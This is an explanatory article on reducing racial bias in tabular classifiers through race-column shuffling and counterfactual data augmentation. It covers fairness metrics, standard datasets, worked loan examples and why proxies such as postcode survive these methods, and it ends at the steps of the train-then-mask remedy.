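# Race permutation and counterfactual data augmentation for reducing bias in tabular classifiers

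## Tabular classifiers, race and the measurement of disparity

Race permutation and counterfactual data augmentation are two methods for making a classifier depend less on race. A classifier is a program that learns from past cases to sort new ones into categories, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. Race permutation, or shuffling, randomly reassigns the race entries among the past cases before the program learns from them. Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of those cases with the race changed. Both methods change the training data but not the learning algorithm. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, class such methods as pre-processing, which works with any model because it ends before training begins.

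Tabular classifiers learn from tables rather than from text or images. Each row is a person. One column is the label, the outcome that the model learns to predict, and the other columns are features, such as income, age and number of previous convictions. The model usually gives each person a score between 0 and 1, and its user picks a threshold. People above the threshold get one prediction and people below it get the other. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2018) uses a threshold of 1/2 for convenience, but a bank can choose any threshold. A bank that raises its threshold lends to fewer people who will default, but also turns away more people who would have repaid.

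### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a column, such as race, sex or age, that decisions should not depend on. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes deleting the column as ineffective, because other columns, called proxies, often carry enough information to predict it. Postcode is a common example, since an address can reveal a good deal about race where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that found US zip codes serving as a proxy for race.

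A lending case from July 2025 concerned a feature that describes an applicant's college and does not record race. The student lender Earnest used a model to decide who could borrow and on what terms, and one of its features was the "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate at which borrowers from the applicant's college default on federal student loans. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that this feature produced unequal results and that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects. According to the allegations in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG Reaches Settlement With Student Loan Company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025), Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to lose out.

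A lender also has reason to consider a college's default rate, since it plausibly helps predict whether the college's next graduate will repay. Most proxies likewise contain some information about race and some about the outcome. Le Quy and colleagues warn that removing every feature correlated with a protected attribute could make the data much less useful for prediction.

### Three measures and ten applicants

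Researchers measure disparity in many ways, and the measures can give completely different results for the same model. In an invented example, five white people and five Black people apply for loans. The lender knows each applicant's savings band, from 1 to 4, and whether the applicant lives in the north or south of the city. Everyone in bands 3 and 4 repays, and everyone in bands 1 and 2 defaults. Three of the five applicants in each racial group repay.

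In this example, two rules score loan applicants. The postcode rule adds 0.1 for each savings band and 0.3 for living in the north. The adjusted rule does the same and also adds 0.3 for Black applicants. Under either rule, applicants who score 0.5 or more get the loan. The last column of the table shows the adjusted rule's result when only the applicant's race changes.

| Applicant | Race | Savings | Postcode | Repays | Postcode rule | Adjusted rule | Adjusted rule, race changed |
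|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | 4 | North | Yes | 0.7, loan | 0.7, loan | 1.0, loan |
| 2 | White | 3 | North | Yes | 0.6, loan | 0.6, loan | 0.9, loan |
| 3 | White | 3 | North | Yes | 0.6, loan | 0.6, loan | 0.9, loan |
| 4 | White | 2 | North | No | 0.5, loan | 0.5, loan | 0.8, loan |
| 5 | White | 2 | South | No | 0.2, refusal | 0.2, refusal | 0.5, loan |
| 6 | Black | 4 | North | Yes | 0.7, loan | 1.0, loan | 0.7, loan |
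| 7 | Black | 4 | South | Yes | 0.4, refusal | 0.7, loan | 0.4, refusal |
| 8 | Black | 3 | South | Yes | 0.3, refusal | 0.6, loan | 0.3, refusal |
| 9 | Black | 2 | South | No | 0.2, refusal | 0.5, loan | 0.2, refusal |
| 10 | Black | 1 | South | No | 0.1, refusal | 0.4, refusal | 0.1, refusal |

The **group gap** is the difference between groups in the share of people who get the favourable prediction. Write R for race, Y for the true outcome and Ŷ for the prediction, with 1 as the favourable value:

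group gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | R = white) − P(Ŷ = 1 | R = Black)

Under the postcode rule, four of five white applicants get a loan and one of five Black applicants does, so the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A gap of zero is called demographic parity or statistical parity. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could meet this standard by choosing carefully among white applicants and carelessly among Black ones, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. They also object that if the groups repay at different rates, even a perfect predictor would violate demographic parity.

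Their alternative is **equalized odds**, which compares only people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | R = white, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | R = Black, Y = y), for y = 1 and y = 0

For y = 1, the condition applies to people who repay. Under the postcode rule, all three white repayers get a loan, but only one of the three Black repayers does. For y = 0, the condition applies to defaulters, and the rule gives a loan to one of the two white defaulters and to neither Black defaulter. The rule therefore violates the condition for both values of y. Le Quy and colleagues add the two absolute differences to get a single number, which here is 2/3 + 1/2, or about 1.17. This number can range from 0 to 2, and a perfect predictor always scores 0.

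The **flip rate** has a different origin, in software testing. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, proposed running a program on an input, changing one characteristic such as race, running it again and checking whether the output had changed. They measured the share of all possible inputs for which it did. Later work mostly counts over the people in a dataset, as Peng, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) do in *Software Engineering Principles for Fairer Systems*. With f for the model and x for a person's other features:

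flip rate = (number of people for whom f(x, white) ≠ f(x, Black)) ÷ (number of people)

The postcode rule has no input for race, so changing anyone's race changes nothing, and its flip rate is 0 out of 10 even though its group gap is 0.6. Any unaware model, one trained without the protected attribute, has a flip rate of zero for the same reason. Galhotra and colleagues describe loan software that uses only income and savings and so lends more often to older people, who on average have more of both. They also mention a real case from 2016, when Amazon's software for choosing where to offer free same-day delivery excluded minority neighbourhoods without explicitly using race as an input.

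Under the adjusted rule, four of five applicants in each group get a loan, so the group gap is 0. In each group, these are all three repayers and one of the two defaulters, so equalized odds holds exactly. But applicants 5, 7, 8 and 9 would each get a different decision if their race were different, so the flip rate is 0.4, which is much worse than before the adjustment.

Which rule is fairer depends on what one objects to. The postcode rule denies loans to applicants 7 and 8 only because of where they live, though they have the savings to repay. That looks like the harm a fairness method ought to undo. But applicants 5 and 9 have the same savings and the same postcode, and under the adjusted rule only the Black applicant gets the loan, which remains open to objection whichever metric is used.

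The flip rate counts changed decisions, not changed scores. Changing race under the adjusted rule moves all ten scores by 0.3, but only four of them cross the threshold. Ghili and colleagues' stricter test for what they call explicit discrimination requires that two people who differ only in the protected attribute get the same score, and the adjusted rule would fail it for all ten applicants. Computing the flip rate also changes only the race entry and leaves the postcode unchanged, whereas counterfactual fairness, a different standard, also updates the features that depend on race.

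Experiments also need a measure of predictive quality. A common one is **AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The ten applicants make 24 pairs of one repayer and one defaulter. The postcode rule ranks the repayer higher in 22 of them, for an AUC of about 0.92, and the adjusted rule does so in all 24, for an AUC of 1. The adjusted rule still lends to two defaulters because its threshold is too low; a cut at 0.6 would approve only the six repayers. AUC does not depend on the threshold, while the group gap and the flip rate do, so one measure can change without the others changing.

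US lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact, a distinction that resembles the one between the flip rate and the group gap. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, and a model whose decision changes when only race changes is doing something close to that. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice falls harder on one group and has no legitimate justification. A large group gap is evidence of the unequal effect, but it doesn't show whether the practice is justified. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims in employment and housing, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, said in its final rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the credit statute does not authorise them. The rule's effective date was 21 July 2026, according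 to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Two organisations sued over the change in October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the plaintiffs' counsel.

### Adult, COMPAS and German Credit

Most experiments on fairness in tabular data use the same few datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) counts 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS and 35 of German Credit in 558 articles published between 2014 and mid-2021.

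| Dataset | People | Label | Usual protected attributes | Disparity in the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Sex, race, age | About 31% of men and 11% of women have the high-income label |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | Re-arrest within two years | Race, sex | Higher re-arrest rate among Black than white defendants |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit | Sex, age | Bad credit: 42.1% of people aged 25 or under, 27.2% of older people |

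Adult comes from the US Current Population Survey of March 1994. About a quarter of people in the dataset have the high-income label. The 20-point difference between men and women is already in the data, so a classifier that got every label right would have a group gap of 0.20 while satisfying equalized odds. Race has five categories, but 86% of the people left after the usual removal of incomplete rows are white, and researchers typically merge everyone else into a single "non-white" group. Such an experiment cannot show whether a model treats two of the merged groups differently. Fabris and colleagues also find the task contrived, since few real decisions depend on predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, and they note that both accuracy and fairness results are very sensitive to the choice of income threshold.

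The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica assembled it to audit the tool for racial bias, using defendants scored by the tool in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. After standard cleaning, 6,172 people remain, 51% of them Black and 34% white. The label is coded 1 for a re-arrest, so the favourable prediction is 0, and anyone comparing group gaps across papers has to check the direction of the difference in each one. A worse problem is that the label records arrests rather than offences, so it depends partly on where police make more arrests. Fabris and colleagues point out that a model can therefore satisfy a fairness criterion on these labels without being fair about actual offending.

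German Credit is the smallest and oldest of the three, with loans made by a regional bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. It has no race column, so researchers who test a race method on it have to substitute sex or age. Sex is a bad choice because it was recorded in a combined column with marital status, and nobody can recover it from there. Fabris and colleagues explain that the original documentation was wrong, and that one code in the column covers single men and also women who were married, separated or divorced. The rates of bad credit that Le Quy and colleagues reported from this column, 35.2% for women and 27.7% for men, are therefore unreliable. The age figures do not have this defect, but they come from people whom the bank had already approved, in a sample that deliberately over-represents bad loans, so they are a poor guide to how often young applicants in general failed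 to repay.

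## How the race column is shuffled and how flipped copies are added

Both methods are easiest to understand when race affects the label directly and no other column contains information about race. For example, a lender might train a model on eight of its past decisions. The label is whether the lender approved the applicant, so the model learns to imitate the lender's decisions.

| Row | Savings band | Approved | Race | Race after shuffle A | Race after shuffle B |
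|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Yes | White | Black | White |
| 2 | 3 | Yes | White | White | White |
| 3 | 2 | Yes | White | Black | Black |
| 4 | 1 | No | White | White | Black |
| 5 | 4 | Yes | Black | White | White |
| 6 | 3 | No | Black | Black | Black |
| 7 | 2 | No | Black | White | Black |
| 8 | 1 | No | Black | Black | White |

Each of the four savings bands has one white and one Black applicant, so the two groups have the same savings. But the lender approved white applicants in bands 2 to 4 and Black applicants only in band 4. Three of four white applicants got a loan and one of four Black applicants did, so the gap in the labels is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A model that has the race column can reproduce this pattern perfectly.

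### Shuffling before training

Shuffling takes four steps:

1. Take the race entries out of the training table.
2. Put them in a random order.
3. Write them back, one per row, leaving every other column as it was.
4. Train the model on the result.

Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification*, shuffle the race column once and then train once. They do this to break the correlation between race and the label. The shuffle also breaks any correlation between race and the other features, but keeps the number of white and Black entries the same. The deployed model receives applicants' real race, but if the method has worked, that entry does not affect the prediction.

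In the table above, shuffle A works perfectly. Two of the four rows now marked White are approvals, and so are two of the four marked Black. Shuffle B is unlucky and leaves a gap of 0.5, as large as the one at the start. There are 70 ways to distribute four White and four Black entries over eight rows, all equally likely:

| Approved rows marked White | Approved rows marked Black | Gap | Number of assignments |
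|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.5 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 36 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.5 | 16 |
| 0 | 4 | −1 | 1 |

The positive and negative gaps cancel, so the average gap is zero. But in 34 of the 70 assignments, the gap is at least 0.5 in either direction. A lender that shuffled this table once would have a nearly 50% chance of a disparity as large as the original.

A shuffle is less likely to leave a large gap between the groups' approval rates by chance when the table is larger, because each group's rate is an average over randomly chosen rows, and averages over more rows vary less. If n rows divide evenly between two races and half of them are approvals, the standard deviation of the gap is 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.38 for eight rows, 0.11 for 80 and 0.035 for 800. With 80 rows, a gap of 0.5 or more occurs in about 15 shuffles in a million.

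When the groups differ in size, the smaller one matters most. With p for the overall share of positive labels, the typical chance gap is approximately

√( p(1 − p) × (1/number of white rows + 1/number of Black rows) )

Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues train on about 30,000 rows of Adult and about 1,650 rows of COMPAS. The formula gives 0.008 for a 30,000-row table in which a tenth of the people are Black and a quarter of the labels are positive. It gives 0.025 for a 1,650-row table in which race and labels are both split evenly. Both values are small compared with the disparities that researchers usually want to remove.

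Even if the gap over the whole table is small, parts of the table can have larger gaps. A decision tree, for example, splits its training data into smaller and smaller subsets. In a subset of eight people, the chance of a large gap is again roughly 34 in 70, and the tree may then split on race because of a pattern the shuffle created.

### Shuffling at test time

Researchers also shuffle group membership after training, to check whether a difference between groups could be due to chance. In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020), DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues first calculate the difference on some measure, such as AUC, from a finished model's results on test data. They then shuffle group membership among the test cases many times and recalculate the difference each time. If the real difference is larger than, say, 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation for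 it.

Shuffling the race column changes only which group's total each person's result is counted in, while the model and its predictions stay the same. The test can therefore detect a disparity but cannot reduce it. It would not detect one in the eight loan decisions, because 34 of the 70 shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one. The lender in the example did use a stricter rule for Black applicants, but eight decisions are too few to establish that statistically.

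The test is exact if the features and outcomes follow the same distribution in both groups, but auditors usually want to know something narrower, such as whether the model's AUC is the same for both. If the groups have equal AUCs but differ in other ways, the test may raise false alarms much too often. DiCiccio and colleagues explain the problem by comparing averages. Suppose one group has 900 people and the other 100, their average scores are equal, and scores in the smaller group have twice the standard deviation. Shuffling mixes the two groups and so understates how much the smaller group's average varies. By the formulas in their paper, a test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one about 25% of the time.

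They fix this by dividing each difference by an estimate of its own standard error before comparing them, which makes the test valid for large samples. They found that some open-source fairness packages contained permutation tests that were invalid for their stated use. Another option is to shuffle positive and negative cases separately, which allows the groups to differ in their share of positives. Some training methods also shuffle within outcome groups.

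Changing race at test time is usually a way to audit a model, as with the flip rate, but it can also help correct the model's decisions. *BiasGuard* (2025) describes a system that creates synthetic copies of incoming cases with the opposite value of the protected attribute and uses them to adjust the model's output without retraining the model.

### Full copying

Full copying gets rid of the luck involved in a shuffle:

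1. Duplicate every row of the training table.
2. In each duplicate, change race to the other group and keep everything else, including the label.
3. Add the duplicates to the original table and train on all of it.

Adding a flipped copy of each of the eight loan applicants gives sixteen rows. The white rows are the four white applicants, three of whom were approved, and the flipped copies of the four Black applicants, one of whom was approved. The Black rows are the four Black applicants and the flipped copies of the four white applicants. Each race now has four approvals in eight rows, a rate of 50%, and the rates also match within each savings band.

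The sixteen-row table is also the average of all possible shuffles. Each of the eight applicants is marked White in 35 of the 70 assignments and Black in the other 35, just as full copying includes each applicant once as White and once as Black.

Adding flipped copies does not show which of the lender's two standards was right. In band 3, the lender approved the white applicant and refused the Black one. After copying, bands 2 and 3 each contain two approvals and two refusals, one of each per race, so the best estimate for anyone in those bands is a score of 0.5. A threshold slightly below 0.5 applies the lenient standard to everyone, and one slightly above it applies the strict standard.

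Each flipped copy also adds an outcome that nobody observed. The copy of row 2 records that the lender approved a Black applicant in band 3, but the lender refused the only real Black applicant in that band. The added outcome is a reasonable correction in this example, because the lender was plainly treating race as a reason to refuse.

Changing race in a table takes one line of code, but making a similar change in text takes more work. *Prediction Sensitivity* (Maughan, Ngong and Near, 2022) describes the usual procedure for language data, in which a person writes a matching counterpart for each sentence, such as one about a male nurse for one about a female nurse. The paper uses an automatic procedure for its own data, where the protected attribute has only two values.

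A researcher should set the test data aside before making any copies. Otherwise one person's original row can end up in the training data and the copy in the test data, and the model will look more accurate than it is.

### Adding the most realistic copies first

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Data Augmentation for Discrimination Prevention and Bias Disambiguation*, proposed adding the copies in stages. They start, as in full copying, with a copy of every row that has the opposite protected value and the same label. They then rank the copies by how realistic they are. Chaudhary, Chaudhari and colleagues (2022), in *FairGen*, describe the ranking:

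1. Divide the real rows by protected attribute and label, which gives four sets for two races and two outcomes.
2. Run k-means clustering, a method that sorts points into clusters and represents each cluster by its average, called its centre.
3. For each copy, measure the distance to the farthest centre among real rows with the same race and label as the copy. The inverse of that distance is the copy's realism score.
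4. Sort the copies by score and add the top k per cent to the real data.

The 2022 survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* also describes adding the copies to the dataset successively. Raising k from 0 to 100 produces a series of tables, from the original data alone to the original data plus a copy of every row.

The eight applicants show how the order can matter. Suppose that each of the four sets has one centre and that savings is the only feature. The only approved Black applicant is in band 4, so the centre for that set is 4. The copy of row 1, a Black applicant approved in band 4, falls exactly on it and ranks at the top. The copy of row 3, a Black applicant approved in band 2, is two bands away and ranks at the bottom. The copies come in three tiers:

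| Copies in the table | White approvals | Black approvals | Gap in labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Rows 1 and 8 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.20 |
| Also rows 2, 4, 5 and 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 0.14 |
| Also rows 3 and 6 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0 |

The first two copies cut the gap in the labels by more than half, but neither contradicts the lender's old rule. A model trained on those ten rows can still fit them perfectly by approving white applicants in band 2 and above but Black applicants only in band 4. Four of the eight applicants would still get a different decision if their race changed, so the flip rate stays at 0.5. Stopping early can therefore narrow the group gap in the training labels while the model still uses race as before. Real data have more features and more centres, so the order will rarely be this tidy, but a copy that goes against the old pattern will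 tend to look unrealistic when realism is judged by that pattern.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested this form of copying on Adult in combination with synthetic data. They gave the enlarged dataset to each of three programs that generate synthetic people, trained a classifier on the output and tested it on real people. For race, they divided the lower group's rate of favourable predictions by the higher group's, so that 1 means equality. Compared with the unmodified data, copying left this ratio at 0.83 with one generator and lowered it with the other two, from 0.94 to 0.79 and from 0.85 to 0.62. These results are weak evidence against copying itself, because the classifiers performed poorly and the generators may also have distorted any balance the copies created. The classifiers' balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positive and negative cases they got right, was between 0.55 and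 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5.

### Selective copying

Selective copying uses a trained model to decide which rows to copy. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues, who call the method a combination of two earlier techniques, one of them Sharma and colleagues', give it as a loop:

1. Train a model on the current table.
2. For each row, compare the model's prediction for the recorded race with its prediction for the other race.
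3. If the two fall on opposite sides of the 0.5 threshold, add a flipped copy of the row with its original label.
4. Retrain on the enlarged table and return to step 2.

The loop ends after 20 rounds of retraining, or earlier if the table exceeds three times its original size. If no prediction changes with race, the table stops growing.

Suppose the first model reproduces the lender's rule exactly for the eight applicants. It approves everyone in band 4 and refuses everyone in band 1, so changing race has no effect in those bands. In bands 2 and 3 it approves white applicants and refuses Black ones, so rows 2, 3, 6 and 7 get flipped copies and the table grows to twelve rows. Each race now has three approvals in six rows. Bands 2 and 3 each contain one approval and one refusal for each race, so using race would not help the second model predict the decisions. This is as balanced as full copying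 but needs four copies instead of eight.

Real data may take several rounds. If changing race still changes a row's prediction after retraining, it also changes the prediction for the row's copy, so both get new copies and the number of rows for that person doubles each round. If predictions kept changing for the same tenth of the original people, the table would be 2.5 times its original size after four rounds and 4.1 times after five, which exceeds the limit. The model would then be training mostly on cases where race had made a difference. This pushes it to stop using race, but also gives those people far more weight than everyone else.

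Unlike full copying, the loop adds copies only for applicants whose score crosses the threshold when their race is flipped. These are also the only changes the flip rate counts. The loop can therefore finish while race still affects scores. For example, a white applicant who scores 0.9 but would score 0.6 as a Black applicant gets no copy. If the lender later raised its threshold to 0.7, that applicant's decision would depend on race.

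The published pseudocode is ambiguous because it uses the same symbol for a row's recorded label and the model's prediction. Read literally, it would replace the recorded labels with predictions, so later models would train on the first model's mistakes. Keeping the recorded labels avoids this and matches how Sharma and colleagues make their copies. In the example, both versions produce the same labels because the first model predicts every label correctly.

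### Deleting rows instead

The same loop can instead delete the rows whose predictions change with race. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues test this version as a simplified form of an earlier method that ranks rows before removing them.

On the eight-row table, deletion removes rows 2, 3, 6 and 7. One approval and one refusal remain for each race, so the gap in the labels is zero. But nobody is left in bands 2 and 3, so the next model has no data on where to draw the line between bands 1 and 4. Copying keeps the conflicting decisions and balances them. The advantage of deletion is that it uses only real people with their real race.

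Agarwal, Chaudhari and Bhowmik (2022), in *Simultaneous Improvement of ML Model Fairness and Performance*, find rows to delete without first training a model. With sex as the protected attribute, they match men who have the favourable label with women who have the unfavourable one if their other features are nearly identical. They rank these people by their number of matches and remove the top 1% or 2%. If a match means having the same savings band, this rule selects the same four rows of the loan table, because row 2 matches row 6 and row 3 matches row 7.

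On Adult, removing 1% meant deleting 217 men and 107 women. With XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, the group gap fell from 0.18 to 0.09, and accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.85. Deleting 324 of more than 32,000 people probably did not cause all of this improvement. The procedure also removes features that correlate with sex and reweights the remaining rows so that men and women have the same rate of favourable labels. Agarwal and colleagues do not report results for those steps without the deletion. Removing 2% instead of 1% left the gap about the same, at 0.10, which also suggests that the other steps caused much of the improvement.

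### More than two racial groups

"The opposite race" has a clear meaning only when the data contain two groups. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues reduce race to white and African American for simplicity. Chaudhary and colleagues did not test copying on combinations of race and sex, because Sharma and colleagues had not specified how to apply it beyond two groups.

Shuffling assigns the race entries to random rows in the same way for any number of categories, and each category keeps its size. However, chance affects small categories more. If a quarter of all labels are positive, the proportion of positive labels in a category with 300 members will typically differ from that in a very large category by about 0.025 after a shuffle.

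Full copying includes a version of each person for every race, so a dataset with G racial groups needs G − 1 added copies of each row. *Towards Fairness and Privacy* (2024) lists five race categories in the Adult dataset: White, Black, Asian-Pacific-Islander, American-Indian-Eskimo and Other. Full copying would expand the 32,561 rows in that paper's version of Adult to 162,805. Covering every combination of race and sex would take ten versions of each person, or 325,610 rows.

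Making one copy of each row, with its race chosen at random from the other groups, adds fewer rows but doesn't fully equalise the labels. If three groups of equal size have approval rates of 80%, 50% and 20%, one random copy per person gives expected rates of 57.5%, 50% and 42.5%. The largest gap falls from 60 points to 15, whereas two copies per person, one for each other race, would bring it to zero.

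In selective copying, changing a person's race may change the prediction for some races and not others. Adding copies only for the races that change the prediction keeps the table smaller, but it can leave the remaining groups with different labels for otherwise similar people. Adding a copy for every race other than the original avoids this.

Full copying also changes the racial make-up of the training data. Each of Adult's five race categories would account for 20% of the rows, although most of the people are white. Weighting each version of a person by that race's share of the original data restores the original proportions and makes each person's weights add up to 1. Race is still exactly unrelated to every other column. The weighted table is the average of all possible shuffles, as the sixteen-row table was for two equal groups.

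The survey of bias mitigation methods describes reweighing, which gives each row a weight based on its race and label instead of adding copies, however many groups there are. The usual weight is the number of rows expected with that combination if race and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number. In the loan table, approved white applicants and refused Black applicants get a weight of 2/3, and the other two rows get a weight of 2. The weighted approval rate is then 50% for both groups. But in band 3 the only white applicant is still approved and the only Black applicant is still refused, so a model can still use race there. Flipped copies remove that pattern because they balance race within each set of otherwise identical people.

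Flipped copies add no new people to the dataset, however the rows are weighted. *Towards Fairness and Privacy* argues against deliberately adding duplicates because they supply no additional information. Flipped copies are useful because they differ from exact duplicates in one column, but the 162,805 rows would still describe only 32,561 people. A confidence interval calculated as if every row were a separate person would be less than half as wide as it should be.

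## Why shuffling and flipped copies leave proxies in place

The eight loan applicants in the previous section had no postcodes, and both racial groups had the same savings, so once the race column was balanced, no other column could act as a proxy for race. Real tables nearly always contain proxies, and when they do, shuffling and full copying achieve about as much as deleting the race column.

### The same best predictor as an unaware model

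Write X for a person's features other than race, Y for the label, R for recorded race and R′ for the race entry after shuffling or copying. Both methods keep each person's X and Y together but make R′ independent of them:

P(X, Y, R′) = P(X, Y) × P(R′)

Full copying achieves this exactly, and a single shuffle of a large table achieves it approximately. The chance of each label, given everything in the new table, is then

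P(Y | X, R′) = P(X, Y) P(R′) ÷ (P(X) P(R′)) = P(Y | X)

A model that minimises squared error or log loss, two common penalties for wrong predictions, estimates the expected label given its inputs. After shuffling or copying, this expectation no longer depends on the race entry and equals E[Y | X], which an unaware model also estimates. Both methods can therefore leave the same indirect bias that Varley and Belle (2019) describe in unaware models in *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models*.

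Expanding the target by race shows how the proxies work:

E[Y | X] = P(white | X) × E[Y | X, white] + P(Black | X) × E[Y | X, Black]

For any given set of features, the best predictor averages the typical labels of white and Black people with those features, weighted by each group's share of them, so in effect it estimates race from the proxies.

Suppose a lender's applicants all have the same savings. In the past, the lender approved 80% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, without looking at postcodes. In the north, 90% of applicants are white and the rest are Black, while in the south these proportions are reversed. After shuffling, the best score for a northerner is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76, and for a southerner it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44.

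| Training data | White, north | White, south | Black, north | Black, south | Group gap with threshold 0.5 | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded race | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Race shuffled, copied or deleted | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.8 | 0 |

Shuffling lowers the flip rate from 1 to 0, but the group gap only falls from 1.0 to 0.8, which is still twice the 0.4 gap in the lender's past decisions. The new model uses postcodes, which the lender never did, and the gap is this large because the threshold turns a moderate difference in scores into a loan for every northerner and a refusal for every southerner.

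This result does not cover selective copying, which adds flipped copies of only some rows. Race stays correlated with the other features among the uncopied rows, and people whose rows are copied get more weight in training than everyone else. The best predictor for the augmented table can therefore differ from the unaware model's.

### Logistic regression and decision trees

The argument so far concerns the best possible predictor, but for full copying it also holds exactly for some common models, such as logistic regression. Logistic regression sums weighted features into a log-odds score and converts that score to a probability. Suppose it adds c to the score of every row marked White and subtracts c from every row marked Black. Each person appears once as White and once as Black with the same label, so a nonzero c improves the fit for one version and worsens it for the other.

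A nonzero race weight c always raises the loss on one version of a person more than it lowers the loss on the other. Take a person who repaid and whose other features give a score of 0, a probability of 0.5. The log loss is 0.69 for each version. With c = 1, it falls to 0.31 for one version and rises to 1.31 for the other, so the average rises to 0.81. The average rises for every person and every nonzero c because log loss curves upwards. The best race weight is therefore exactly zero, and the other weights are those of an unaware model. However, software that penalises the intercept (the constant term in the score) along with the other weights can leave a small weight on race if race is coded as 0 and 1.

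A greedy decision tree chooses, at each step, the split that best separates positive from negative labels. Until it splits on race, every subset it makes of a fully copied table contains both versions of each person in that subset. Splitting on race would produce two halves with identical labels, so the gain is zero, and any feature that separates the labels even slightly is a better choice. A random forest, though, trains each tree on a random draw of rows, which can include one version of a person and miss the other, so race may look slightly useful by chance, as it can in a shuffled table.

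### Omitted-variable bias

Leaving a variable out of a model can distort the weights of the remaining variables if the missing variable affects the outcome and is correlated with any of them. Ghili and colleagues use this effect, called omitted-variable bias, to explain why deleting a protected attribute creates proxies.

A small example gives exact numbers. Let A stand for race, with the values 0 and 1 equally likely. Let u be random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, unrelated to race. Then define one feature and one outcome:

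X = 2A + u

Y = X + 2A

Y could be the credit limit a lender sets, in some convenient unit. The average limit is 4 higher in group 1 than in group 0. Half of this difference comes from group 1's higher X and half from a direct bonus for race.

A linear regression on both X and A recovers the rule exactly, with a weight of 1 on X. Without A, the weight on X is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The variance of A is 1/4, so the variance of X is 4 × 1/4 + 1 = 2, and the covariance of X and A is 2 × 1/4 = 1/2. The covariance of X and Y is then 2 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, which gives a weight of 3/2. Shuffling or copying also gives a weight of 3/2, because the new race column is unrelated to both X and Y.

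| How the model uses race | Prediction | Group difference in mean score |
|---|---|---|
| In training and prediction | X + 2A | 4 |
| Deleted, shuffled or fully copied | 0.5 + 1.5X | 3 |
| In training, then held at its average for everyone | X + 1 | 2 |

Shuffling removes only half of the direct bonus, and the other half returns through X. In general, the share that returns is the squared correlation between race and X, which is 0.5 here. If the noise had a variance of 1/9, the squared correlation would be 0.9 and the group difference would be 3.8. With a variance of 9, the group difference would be 2.2. When there are many features, the share is the proportion of the variation in race that a linear regression on all of them explains, so each added proxy can increase it. A more flexible model can bring back slightly more of the bonus. If u is normally distributed, the best predictor, linear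 or not, leaves a group difference of about 3.1.

The larger weight does not necessarily change who gets a loan. Both 0.5 + 1.5X and X + 1 rise with X, so a lender that approved the top half of applicants would choose the same people with either formula. The approvals can change if the lender uses a fixed cut-off, or if the model has several features and the proxy gains weight relative to the others.

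Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, give an example with two features. Clerks set interest rates using salary and race, and charge white applicants less. Salary is unrelated to race, but postcode has a correlation of r with it. If all the variables are on the same scale, the clerks' rule and the model trained without race are

clerks: rate = base − salary − race

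model: rate = base − salary − r × postcode

The clerks paid no attention to addresses, but the model trained on their decisions has learned redlining, the practice of giving worse terms to people in minority neighbourhoods. Grabowicz and colleagues call this induced discrimination, meaning that a feature associated with the protected attribute has gained influence it did not have in the original decisions.

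Omitted-variable bias can also hurt a group that has better outcomes overall. Ghili and colleagues describe eight invented college applicants. The college admits three of four from the protected group and two of four from the other group. But when two applicants, one from each group, have identical test scores and extracurricular records, it admits only the one outside the protected group. The protected applicants do better overall because their test scores are much higher. A model trained without the group column can put too little weight on test scores, because high scores are a sign of belonging to the group the college penalises. A method that equalised admission rates would hurt the protected group further, for example by changing one of its admissions to a refusal.

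### Train then mask

Ghili and colleagues' remedy is to remove the protected attribute after training instead of before. Their method, train then mask, has three steps:

1. Train a model on all the features, including the protected attribute.
2. When making predictions, give everyone the same value of that attribute. For example, treat everyone as female.
3. Add a constant to all the scores, chosen to maximise accuracy on a separate validation set.

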